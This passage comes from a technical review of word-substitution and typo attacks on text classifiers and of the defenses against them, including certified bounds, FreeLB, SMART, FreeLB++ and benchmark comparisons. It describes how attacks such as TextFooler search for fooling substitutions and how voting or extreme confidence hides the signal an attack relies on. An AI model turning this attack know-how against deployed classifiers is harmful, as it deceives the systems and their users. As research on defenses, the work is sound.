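The reported gains are hard to interpret. On Yahoo! Answers, a convolutional network trained with Bouri and colleagues' method kept 90.7% accuracy under particle swarm search, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. But Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, and its clean accuracy was 63.3%. If the attacked texts are typical, the model classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. They took the 67.3% from the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts as randomly sampled and mentions no such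 filter. If the 2025 paper didn't filter its texts, the newer method did worse.

### How far the proofs reach toward transformers

Neither growth bound paper certifies a transformer. The newer one tests only convolutional networks and BiLSTMs. The 2025 paper feeds embeddings from a frozen BERT into a smaller classifier, and this combination kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews. However, swapping one word can change BERT's output at every position, and the growth bound matrix does not limit the size of that change.

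IBP also has trouble with transformers that read word pieces, because a word and its synonym may have different numbers of pieces. Goyal and colleagues cite avoiding this problem as an advantage of methods that treat the model as a closed box. Smoothing is such a method, so it can certify a large language model used as a classifier, but voting over 135 copies takes 135 times as much computation as a single answer. Text generation is harder to certify because there is no short list of labels to vote on. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* leaves open whether IBP could give useful bounds even for translation.

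### When the attacker uses a different list

Proofs based on synonym lists assume that the defender knows the attacker's substitution set. Bouri and Saoud call this unrealistic, since an attacker need not use the defender's list. If "spotless" is on the list for "perfect" and "flawless" is not, a certificate for the review doesn't cover the version with "flawless". In the 50,000-word vocabulary described above, 24,389 words had no substitutes, so the certificates don't cover any replacement of those words.

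Even a small change in which substitutes are allowed can invalidate the guarantee. The 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB covers only substitutes that also pass a language model's check for plausible wording. When Dong and colleagues ran the PWWS attack without this check, the IBP-trained convolutional network's accuracy fell to 69.5%, below the certified minimum. The drop was probably small because IBP training had used the unfiltered substitute lists.

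RanMASK's counting argument requires a limit on the number of replaced words but no synonym list, so its certificate also covers replacing "perfect" with "dreadful". If a few such changes reverse the meaning of a review, the certificate guarantees that the model will keep the old label, which is now wrong.

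## How do FreeLB, SMART and similar methods train on perturbed embeddings?

Embedding-space adversarial training shifts a text's embeddings a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the shifted embeddings. It needs no synonym list or search over real texts. Researchers designed FreeLB and SMART, the best-known methods of this kind, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

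### One gradient step

Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings of a text into one long vector $s$ and shift it by

$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y)$$

Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, and $\epsilon$ sets how far the embeddings move. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 1, the shift $r$ is (0.6, 0.8). Training then lowers the sum of the losses at $s$ and $s+r$.

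A model could make such shifts harmless just by learning longer embeddings. If every embedding grew tenfold, a shift of length $\epsilon$ would be a tenth as large relative to them. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescale the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the vocabulary, weighting words by their frequency.

Their "virtual" variant needs no labels. Instead of raising the loss, it looks for the shift that most changes the model's own prediction, as measured by

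$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,s+r)\big)$$

With no shift, the two predictions are identical and the divergence between them is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. The program therefore adds a small random vector first and takes the gradient at that point. This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the program can also train on the 50,000 unlabeled reviews that come with IMDB.

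On IMDB, an LSTM's error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21% with the labeled method and to 5.91% with the virtual one. Random shifts helped less, giving 7.20% on labeled reviews alone and 6.78% with unlabeled reviews added. One reason is that a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review in this experiment has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 coordinates, so a random shift typically moves only about 1/250 as far along the gradient as an adversarial shift of the same length.

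Adversarial training also changed the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-nearest neighbor of "good" to the 19th. A language model gives the two words similar embeddings because they fit into the same sentences. However, the virtual method raised the error rate on short film-review snippets from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on millions of unlabeled sentences outweighed the loss on the few labeled ones.

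### FreeLB

A single step may not get close to the worst shift in the ball. PGD takes several steps, but each one needs a forward and a backward pass, and standard PGD training uses those passes only to find the shift. The same backward pass can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses each backward pass for both purposes. It does this during fine-tuning, when a developer trains a pretrained model such as BERT on a particular task.

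For each batch of texts with embeddings $X$, FreeLB works as follows:

1. Draw a random shift $\delta_0$ inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$.
2. Run the model forward and backward on $X+\delta_{t-1}$.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the shift a distance $\alpha$ uphill, and return it to the ball if it has left.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the parameters once with the total.

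In symbols, with $\tau$ as the learning rate and $G_0=0$, the updates are

$$G_t=G_{t-1}+\tfrac1K\nabla_\theta L(\theta,X+\delta_{t-1},y)$$

$$\delta_t=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert}\right),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,G_K$$

FreeLB trains the model on $K$ shifted versions of each text, as if the batch were $K$ times as large, hence the name "free large-batch". An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the parameters after every ascent step, so each shift was computed for parameters that have since changed. FreeLB keeps the parameters fixed until all $K$ steps are done.

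FreeLB searches only briefly for the inner maximum. Zhu and colleagues use two or three rounds on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, and the model never trains on the shift from the last round. On CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.025. The random start is typically about 0.12 long, and the shifts used in training add at most two ascent steps to it, which together contribute no more than 0.05. Most of the shift's length is therefore random, although the small part that follows the gradient can still affect the loss more.

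Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so if the pattern changes each round, every round attacks a slightly different network. FreeLB avoids this by keeping one pattern for all $K$ rounds. On CoLA, RoBERTa-large reached a median score of 71.1 with a fixed pattern, 69.3 with new patterns and 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, so about half the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from keeping the pattern fixed.

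On GLUE's hidden test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. The FreeLB ensemble used seven models per task. Small tasks tended to benefit most. BERT-base gained 3.7 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but only 0.1 on SST-2, which has 67,000. However, its score fell slightly on MRPC, another small task.

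Even small gains are notable because adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% and 15% on two standard image datasets. They say they aim for better accuracy on new examples, not security.

### SMART

A large model can fit a small dataset so closely that it does worse on new text. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, try to prevent this by adding two penalties to ordinary fine-tuning. One of them limits how far the model's output can move when its input embeddings move slightly:

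$$R_s(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embeddings of text $i$, and $f$ gives the predicted probabilities. For classifiers, $\ell_s$ adds the KL divergence in both directions:

$$\ell_s(P,Q)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a review. The penalty is 0.08 if a shift in the embeddings lowers this probability to 0.8, and 0.54 if the shift lowers it to 0.6. The predicted label is still "positive" in both cases, so SMART also discourages changes in probability that would not cause a mistake.

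The other penalty, called a proximal term, keeps each new version of the model close to earlier versions:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda R_s(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big)$$

The reference parameters $\tilde\theta_t$ are a moving average of the model's past parameters, so a single batch cannot pull the predictions far from what the model has learned. The term that uses them compares outputs on the original, unperturbed text. In practice, training takes one ordinary optimizer step at a time on this objective instead of minimizing it exactly.

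The perturbation moves each coordinate by at most 0.00001, and the program finds it with a single ascent step. Zhang and colleagues' proofs for BERT covered no change to the text, yet even the smallest shifts in them were a hundred times as large.

RoBERTa-large scored higher with SMART than with FreeLB on six of eight GLUE tasks. To find out which part of SMART mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained BERT-base with one penalty removed at a time. The table gives scores on three tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

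| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 89.0 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 90.8 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.2 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.3 |

On the smaller tasks, SMART's smoothness penalty and proximal term look more like substitutes, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. The proximal term, which involves no adversarial perturbation, alone gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points that SMART gains on RTE and 1.8 of the 2.3 on MRPC. On MNLI, which has far more training data, the smoothness penalty accounts for most of the gain.

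### Changes to the perturbation and to pretraining

FreeLB starts from a new random shift for each batch and applies a single limit to the shift of the whole text. *TAVAT* (token-aware virtual adversarial training; Li and Qiu, 2020) changes both. It keeps a table with one stored shift per vocabulary entry, so the word "perfect" starts from the shift it ended with the last time it appeared. It also scales each token's shift by its size relative to the largest in the text, which gives more room to tokens with larger shifts. With BERT-base on RTE, these changes raised the score from 70.0 to 74.0, and removing either one lowered it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. When Li and Qiu added the finished table to BERT's original embeddings and fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, it scored 72.0, compared with 63.5 without the table. Much of the gain seems to come from better starting embeddings.

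*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALUM, which applies a smoothness penalty like SMART's during pretraining, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. The penalty compares the model's predictions with each other rather than with the original word, which suits this stage because several words may fit a gap. ALUM omits the proximal term, which the paper describes as slow, and trains normally for 500,000 steps before adding the penalty for another 500,000. Each step with the penalty takes about 1.5 times as long, so the paper also compares ALUM with a BERT model trained normally for about the same total time. Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI, the longer-trained BERT 85.0% and ALUM 85.8%. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary training hardly improved RoBERTa-large, but ALUM raised its score from 90.2% to 90.9%.

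### Counting the passes

The table gives the number of passes needed for one parameter update. The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes, following *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020).

| Training method | Forward | Backward | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F (random noise) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
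| ALUM, 1 ascent step | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| SMART, 1 ascent step | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| FreeLB, $K=3$ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| PGD, 3 ascent steps | 4 | 4 | 12 |

PGD needs $K$ forward and backward passes to find the shift and one more of each to train on it, whereas FreeLB trains during the search and needs only $K$ of each. SMART needs one more forward pass than ALUM because it also runs the averaged model. Aghajanyan and colleagues count only two forward passes for SMART, which seems to leave out the averaged model's pass and a repeated pass on the shifted embeddings. Measured slowdowns can be smaller than the pass counts suggest. ALUM's count is 2.3 times that of ordinary training, but its measured training time is only 1.5 times as long. All of these methods need far less computation than online training with a search over words.

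R3F, proposed by Aghajanyan and colleagues, needs even less computation because it replaces the ascent step with random noise from a normal or uniform distribution. It keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the prediction. In its best of ten runs with RoBERTa-large, R3F matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI and scored 71.2 on CoLA, compared with 70.6 for SMART. FreeLB scored 71.1 on CoLA, but that is the median of five runs, so R3F's higher best score does not show that random noise works better.

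R3F's results suggest that the adversarial direction adds little in this setting, which is the opposite of what Miyato and colleagues found. Among other differences between the two experiments, Miyato and colleagues trained LSTMs with much less pretraining, while Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer that may mainly need protection from overfitting. R3F's results and SMART's strong results from the proximal term alone make it doubtful that searching for adversarial directions explains most of the GLUE gains.

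### What the papers tested about robustness

A higher GLUE score is not evidence that a model resists attacks, because GLUE's ordinary test sets contain none. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to further shifts of the embeddings. They ran 2,000 PGD steps around each test example and recorded the largest increase in loss. With FreeLB, the median increase fell from 0.00051 to 0.00030 on RTE and from 0.00061 to 0.00014 on CoLA.

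They also argue that an attacker who can shift embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because shifts can reach points that no text can. This holds only if the ball of allowed shifts around each embedding also contains the embeddings of the words a text attacker would use.

Li and Qiu ran one test with real word substitutions, using TextFooler on IMDB. TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 13.6% to 15.8%. TextFooler had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1% and used almost twice as many queries, but it still succeeded on about 84% of the reviews it attacked, down from 85%. Even the small accuracy gain is uncertain, because Li and Qiu report a clean accuracy of 98.9% for TAVAT in this test but 95.7% on the same dataset in their main results.

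Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a dataset that people wrote to fool models. Each writer saw a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote statements with that label until a model misclassified one or the writer ran out of tries. Other people checked the label of every statement that fooled the model, and the test set contains only those that passed. For example, one passage describes melee weapons as made for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The model wrongly classified the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as correct.

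The writers worked in three rounds, against a stronger model each time. On the full test set, ordinary RoBERTa-large scored 53.7% and SMART 57.1%, a gain of 3.4 points. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points on the test set, but their 49.7% baseline is RoBERTa's score on a harder subset, written by people whose work does not appear in the training data. Nearly all the improvement came in the third round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%. In the first round, it fell from 73.8% to 72.4%.

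ALUM scored 57.0% on the same test set, and its paper makes the same mismatched comparison. ALUM also improved BERT on a version of the question-answering dataset SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages. The F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, rose from 54.0 to 60.4. Longer ordinary training raised it to 56.2, about a third of that gain.

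These are useful tests of difficult language, but they are weak evidence of accuracy under attack. The test writers targeted other models, and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the SMART or ALUM models. Stored examples were also a poor guide to accuracy under attack in the A2T experiments.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a broader benchmark, found that SMART raised RoBERTa-large's average score on adversarial versions of GLUE tasks by 3.71 points and also improved its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it calls the robustness gains from existing training methods "incremental". In Ivgi and Berant's word-substitution tests, FreeLB helped much more on IMDB than on BoolQ. FreeLB++, a later extension, was designed to resist word substitutions.

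### Use in 2026

Researchers still use FreeLB to stabilize training and as a standard defense for comparison. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes it as a baseline with three inner steps and settings from the original paper.

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried FreeLB in a research competition. Their classifier had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, even when its conclusion was implausible. In the part of the competition where arguments also contained irrelevant premises, adding FreeLB to a system that already had three other training penalties raised the ranking score from 45.03 to 57.53. This score combines accuracy with a measure of bias toward plausible conclusions.

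Shaikh and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less computation. They paired each simply worded argument with a more complicated rewording and used a KL penalty to make the model's predictions agree. This penalty compares real texts and needs no gradient ascent. When it replaced both FreeLB and a similar consistency penalty, the system again scored 57.53. The team then dropped FreeLB because of the computation it required and used the KL penalty with a larger model, which scored 100. The tie at 57.53 is weak evidence that the methods are equally good in general, because the accuracies suggest a test set of only about 190 arguments. In that case, the tied systems each made one mistake, compared with four for the system without FreeLB or the KL penalty.

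One-step perturbations also remain in use. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies them to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. The method shifts each embedding coordinate by a fixed amount (0.0001 is recommended) in the direction that raises the loss. Continuous adversarial training adapts embedding perturbations to train large language models to resist jailbreaks.

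## Which word-substitution defenses hold up under the same attacks?

Most of the scores so far come from papers that chose their own attacks, synonym lists and limits. A defense with 77% accuracy under attack in one paper may therefore be weaker than a defense with 60% in another. In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues ran the same attacks against ten existing defenses and a new one, FreeLB++. They trained BERT with each defense on AG News and IMDB.

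### How the benchmark limits the attacks

An attack without limits can succeed by rewriting most of the text, so Li and colleagues set four:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. This is meant to preserve the meaning, and the threshold follows TextFooler's.
- Each word has at most 50 substitutes, because longer lists include more words that are not really synonyms.
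- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review. Changing more makes the text less like the original.
- The number of queries is at most 50 times the number of words, which is enough for a greedy attack.

The second and third limits were chosen by running five greedy attacks on ordinary BERT and varying one limit at a time. For example, allowing more than 50 substitutes hardly reduced accuracy further.

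The benchmark's scores measure resistance to greedy attacks only. Li and colleagues left out genetic and particle swarm search because both were slow and did poorly within the query limit.

The final tests used TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger (which can swap words as well as misspell them) on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. Defenses could not use the attacker's synonym list. Defenses that combine predictions over many altered copies of a text had to average the classifier's scores instead of counting votes.

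The table shows accuracy on clean text and under attack. "Augmentation" means adding an attack's examples, generated in advance, to the training data, which gave this defense information about the attacker that the others lacked.

| Defense | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-ATTACK | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
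| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ was almost 13 points ahead of every other defense under TextFooler, with no loss of clean accuracy. Under BERT-ATTACK, which takes its substitutes from a language model, it scored 41.8%, below plain FreeLB at 43.9% and RanMASK at 49.5%. With 1,000 texts, each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so FreeLB's lead over FreeLB++ could be due to chance, but RanMASK's probably isn't. On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks, although it beat SAFER by only 1.4 points under BERT-ATTACK.

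### Why FreeLB++ allows larger perturbations

FreeLB keeps its shifts inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and FreeLB++ removes this limit. Each step has length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the shift $\delta_t$ satisfies

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\lVert\delta_0\rVert+t\alpha$$

The random starting shift $\delta_0$ is small, so the largest possible shift is about $t$ times $\alpha$. Taking more steps therefore lets the program train on points farther from the original text.

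Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. When they varied the number, accuracy under attack peaked near 30 steps, while clean accuracy peaked at five. Both fell after their peaks, possibly because the shifted embeddings had become too different from those of the original text.

Raising FreeLB's norm limit improved its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 30.5% with a limit of 0.01 to 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit gave the same result as setting it to 1, because the steps never reached that far. A larger limit did not help under BERT-ATTACK, which draws its substitutes from a different source. Accuracy there was 43.6% with the smallest limit and 42.5% with the largest.

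Part of the gap between FreeLB and FreeLB++ may come from a weak baseline. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical limit, but *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* lists the original FreeLB settings as 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the dataset. FreeLB scored 31.6% in the main comparison, close to its score with a limit of 0.01.

### When the defender knows the attacker's synonyms

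DNE kept 77.2% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack in its own paper, but only 28.0% under TextFooler in the benchmark. The two tests used different models and attacks, and the defender had the attacker's synonym list in only one of them.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the synonym list by giving it to three defenses. Under TextFooler on AG News, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. All three still scored below FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list.

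Even in the main tests, the defender's and attacker's synonym lists overlapped. About 70% of the words on the defender's list also had entries on the attacker's, and for those words, 73% of the defender's synonyms were on the attacker's list too. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the attacker's synonyms were on the defender's list. That figure is more relevant to the defense, because an attacker benefits from substitutes that the defender never trained on. Since a real attacker can use any list, the scores from tests where the two sides didn't share a list are the better guide to practical robustness.

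### How voting hides the attack's signal

SAFER can combine its results on the altered copies of a text by averaging the scores or by giving each copy one vote. Switching from averaging to voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%.

Suppose a model gives "sports" a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 copies of a news item, and swapping one word lowers it to 0.90. If the defense averages the probabilities, the attack can measure the drop, keep the swap and look for another. But if it counts votes, the result is 100 votes for "sports" both before and after the swap, so the attack treats the swap as useless, even though a few more like it might change the label.

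RanMASK's results fit this explanation. When it hides only 5% of the words, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way. Voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6% at this setting. When it hides 90%, the copies differ more, so an attacker can learn more from the vote counts about the effect of a swap, and voting raised accuracy only from 37.9% to 47.9%.

Voting may still hinder an attacker who sees only the vote counts. But one with access to the model could use the average scores to guide the search, then check whether the vote changes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers average the scores when comparing defenses.

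### Extreme confidence has a similar effect

A single classifier can hide the same information if its probabilities barely change from one text to another. The softmax function that produces these probabilities can first divide the scores by a temperature $T$, as in Gumbel-softmax sampling. Changing $T$ never changes which label has the highest probability. But suppose the correct label has a score of 4 and the only other label has 0. If a swap lowers the 4 to 3, the probability of the correct label at $T=1$ falls from 98.2% to 95.3%. At $T=0.1$, both probabilities round to 100% in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, so the attack cannot detect progress.

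In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on film-review sentences. A very low temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, even though the model gave every text the same label as before. The texts that fool the model still existed, but TextFooler found fewer of them.

Training can cause this by accident. Gradient normalization, for example, made models almost 100% confident in nearly all their predictions. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.9% to 58.0%. An attacker can undo most such gains by adjusting the temperature before searching, so Raina and colleagues recommend this adjustment in every robustness test. Without gradient normalization, the defenses from the 2021 benchmark had little effect on these sentences. Accuracy under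 TextFooler was 19.5% with FreeLB and 15.1% with ASCC, compared with 17.8% for ordinary training.

### Later tests of FreeLB++

The 2021 ranking only partly holds. FreeLB++'s scores are reproducible, but newer defenses outperform it, and its lead over an older defense disappears under a gradient-based attack.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reran FreeLB++ under the 2021 limits and averaged the results over five random seeds. On AG News, its accuracy was 54.7% under TextFooler and 44.6% under BERT-ATTACK, both close to the original results. Training FreeLB++ took 10.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

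RSMI, a 2023 defense that combines randomized smoothing with masking, had about the same accuracy as FreeLB++ under TextFooler on AG News (52.6%) and much higher accuracy on IMDB (60.0%, compared with 44.2%). ATINTER, another newer defense, has a language model rewrite each text before classification. It was more accurate than RSMI on AG News (68.0%) but much less accurate on IMDB (25.0%).

The same researchers also used attacks that require the model's gradients. T-PGD adapts PGD to text, and SemAttack optimizes changes to the embeddings. The table compares these attacks with TextFooler. InfoBERT, also in the 2021 benchmark, adds penalties during fine-tuning that limit how much irrelevant information the model keeps about its input.

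| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, T-PGD | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 10.2% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| InfoBERT | 35.5% | 32.1% | 29.2% | 2.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7% | 19.6% | 44.2% | 3.4% |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 84.5% | 59.4% | 82.1% | 28.2% |

FreeLB++ beats InfoBERT by 19 points under TextFooler on AG News but loses by 12.5 points under T-PGD. SemAttack defeats both defenses almost completely on IMDB, but on AG News FreeLB++ kept 58.2% accuracy under it and InfoBERT kept 47.1%. Gradient-based attacks therefore do not always reverse the ranking.

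DiffuseDef adds random noise to BERT's final internal representation of a text. A small network trained to predict the noise then removes it in several steps, and the classifier uses the average of ten cleaned copies. DiffuseDef kept 80.3% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News without FreeLB++ training, only about four points lower than with it. Without averaging, accuracy fell to 64.2%.

Some of DiffuseDef's protection may resemble the voting effect. The DiffuseDef paper says that randomness in the model's internal representations makes its scores uncertain, so the words that matter are harder for an attacker to find. An attack that averaged scores over repeated queries could show how much protection remains without this uncertainty.

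*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) uses randomness as its main defense, without changing how the model was trained. Adding randomness to a FreeLB model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB. Even without it, the FreeLB model scored 18 points higher on AG News than in the 2021 benchmark, so results for the same method can vary considerably between papers.

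Copying scores between papers can create misleading comparisons. Bouri and Saoud list 45.3% for FreeLB++ on IMDB next to 90.6% for their own method. Their figures for FreeLB++ and eight other defenses match the 2021 benchmark apart from small rounding differences, but they attacked their own model with TextFooler's default settings instead of the benchmark's limits. The 45-point gap therefore does not measure how much better their method is.

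### One large step instead of many small ones

FreeLB++ is slow partly because it computes a new gradient at every perturbation step. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) suggests that most of these steps may be unnecessary. On IMDB, one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of the embedding coordinates.

FAT takes one step of length 0.2, starting from a small random shift in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch. This saves enough computation to train for 30 epochs in about the time five-step PGD needs for 10.

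FAT kept 62.3% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and 70.8% on IMDB. With a purely random starting shift, it kept 60.8% and 67.3%, so reusing earlier directions accounts for only a small part of its robustness. Yang and colleagues did not test FreeLB++ and took their baseline scores from another paper, so these results don't show whether FAT or FreeLB++ is better.

FAT's accuracy fell to 26.5% on AG News and 46.8% on IMDB under Guo and colleagues' gradient-based attack, which searches over mixtures of the whole vocabulary. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell to 0.4% on each dataset, so FAT still helped considerably.

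On IMDB, *Subspace Defense* (2024) also reports much higher scores than FreeLB's. Under TextFooler, FreeLB scored 34.7%, the RobustT defense scored 71.0%, and the paper's own method scored 78.6%. The comparison did not include FreeLB++.

### Defenses that need no attack during training

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the benchmark to six datasets and newer models, using all the available test texts. Its version of FreeLB took five steps of length 0.03, so it could move the embeddings at most 0.15 from the starting point. The norm limit of 1 therefore had no effect, which made the method similar to FreeLB++ with far fewer steps.

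FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, barely improved BERT's robustness to TextFooler on the film-review dataset SST-2. Accuracy under attack was 6.6% after ordinary training and 8.6% with FreeLB. It was 41.6% after high-temperature training, which divides the classifier's scores by 10 before computing the loss and needs no adversarial examples. High-temperature training took at most about 10% longer than ordinary training, while FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long.

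Raina and colleagues proposed high-temperature training as a way to gain real robustness. But a model trained this way can learn larger scores to compensate for dividing them by the temperature. If the scores are then not divided at test time, the model's probabilities become extreme and can hide the signal the attack relies on. Wang and Lin used the attacks' default settings, which do not adjust the temperature, so their results don't show how much of the 33-point lead over FreeLB is real robustness.

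PuRe, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, changes the model's internal representation instead. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each token's final vector, and let $v_1$ be the direction that accounts for the largest share of these vectors' total squared length. PuRe removes this direction from every vector:

$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

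The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual, with this step included. The idea is that an attack can exploit a dominant direction to make a small change in the text have a large effect.

On SST-2, BERT with PuRe kept 30.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 12.6% for PGD, 10.9% for DNE, 10.8% for FreeLB and 7.6% for SAFER. PuRe's clean accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the paraphrase task MRPC, DNE led with 22.0% under TextFooler, ahead of PuRe at 17.2% and FreeLB at 11.5%, but DNE's clean accuracy was 11 points below that of ordinary BERT.

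PuRe helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer generative language model. On SST-2, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to only 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread information over more directions, so removing one has less effect.

In 2026, *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* combined a version of PuRe with two methods that flag uncertain answers, using the language model Llama 3 8B. Like the two comparisons from 2025, it includes plain FreeLB but not FreeLB++ with its full 30 steps, so none of the three shows whether FreeLB++ would outperform defenses that need no attack during training.

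## How much does training on misspelled text help?

Training on misspelled text helps a lot when later inputs contain the same kinds of misspelling. It has helped much less against an attacker who can try many typos and pick the most harmful one.

### What one typo does to a model

A word-level model usually has no embedding for a misspelled word, so it replaces the word with a single "unknown" token. "Beuatiful" and "beautifl" then become the same input. The model loses the word, but the attacker has little control over what replaces it.

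A subword model such as BERT splits a misspelled word into pieces. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "inspird", a typo for "inspire", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". An extra letter at the end of a word can do less damage, since "robustnesss" still begins with the pieces "robust" and "ness".

In a character-level model, a typo changes the letter sequences that the first layers detect. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", their classifier's internal representation of the word became closest to that of "moral".

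Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that misspellings lowered the accuracy of models that see letters or word pieces more than that of a word-level model, even though most of each misspelled word is still there. They let an attacker make the most harmful single-character edit to each film-review sentence. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-level BiLSTM, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-level one, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses word pieces.

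### Random typos and human errors in translation

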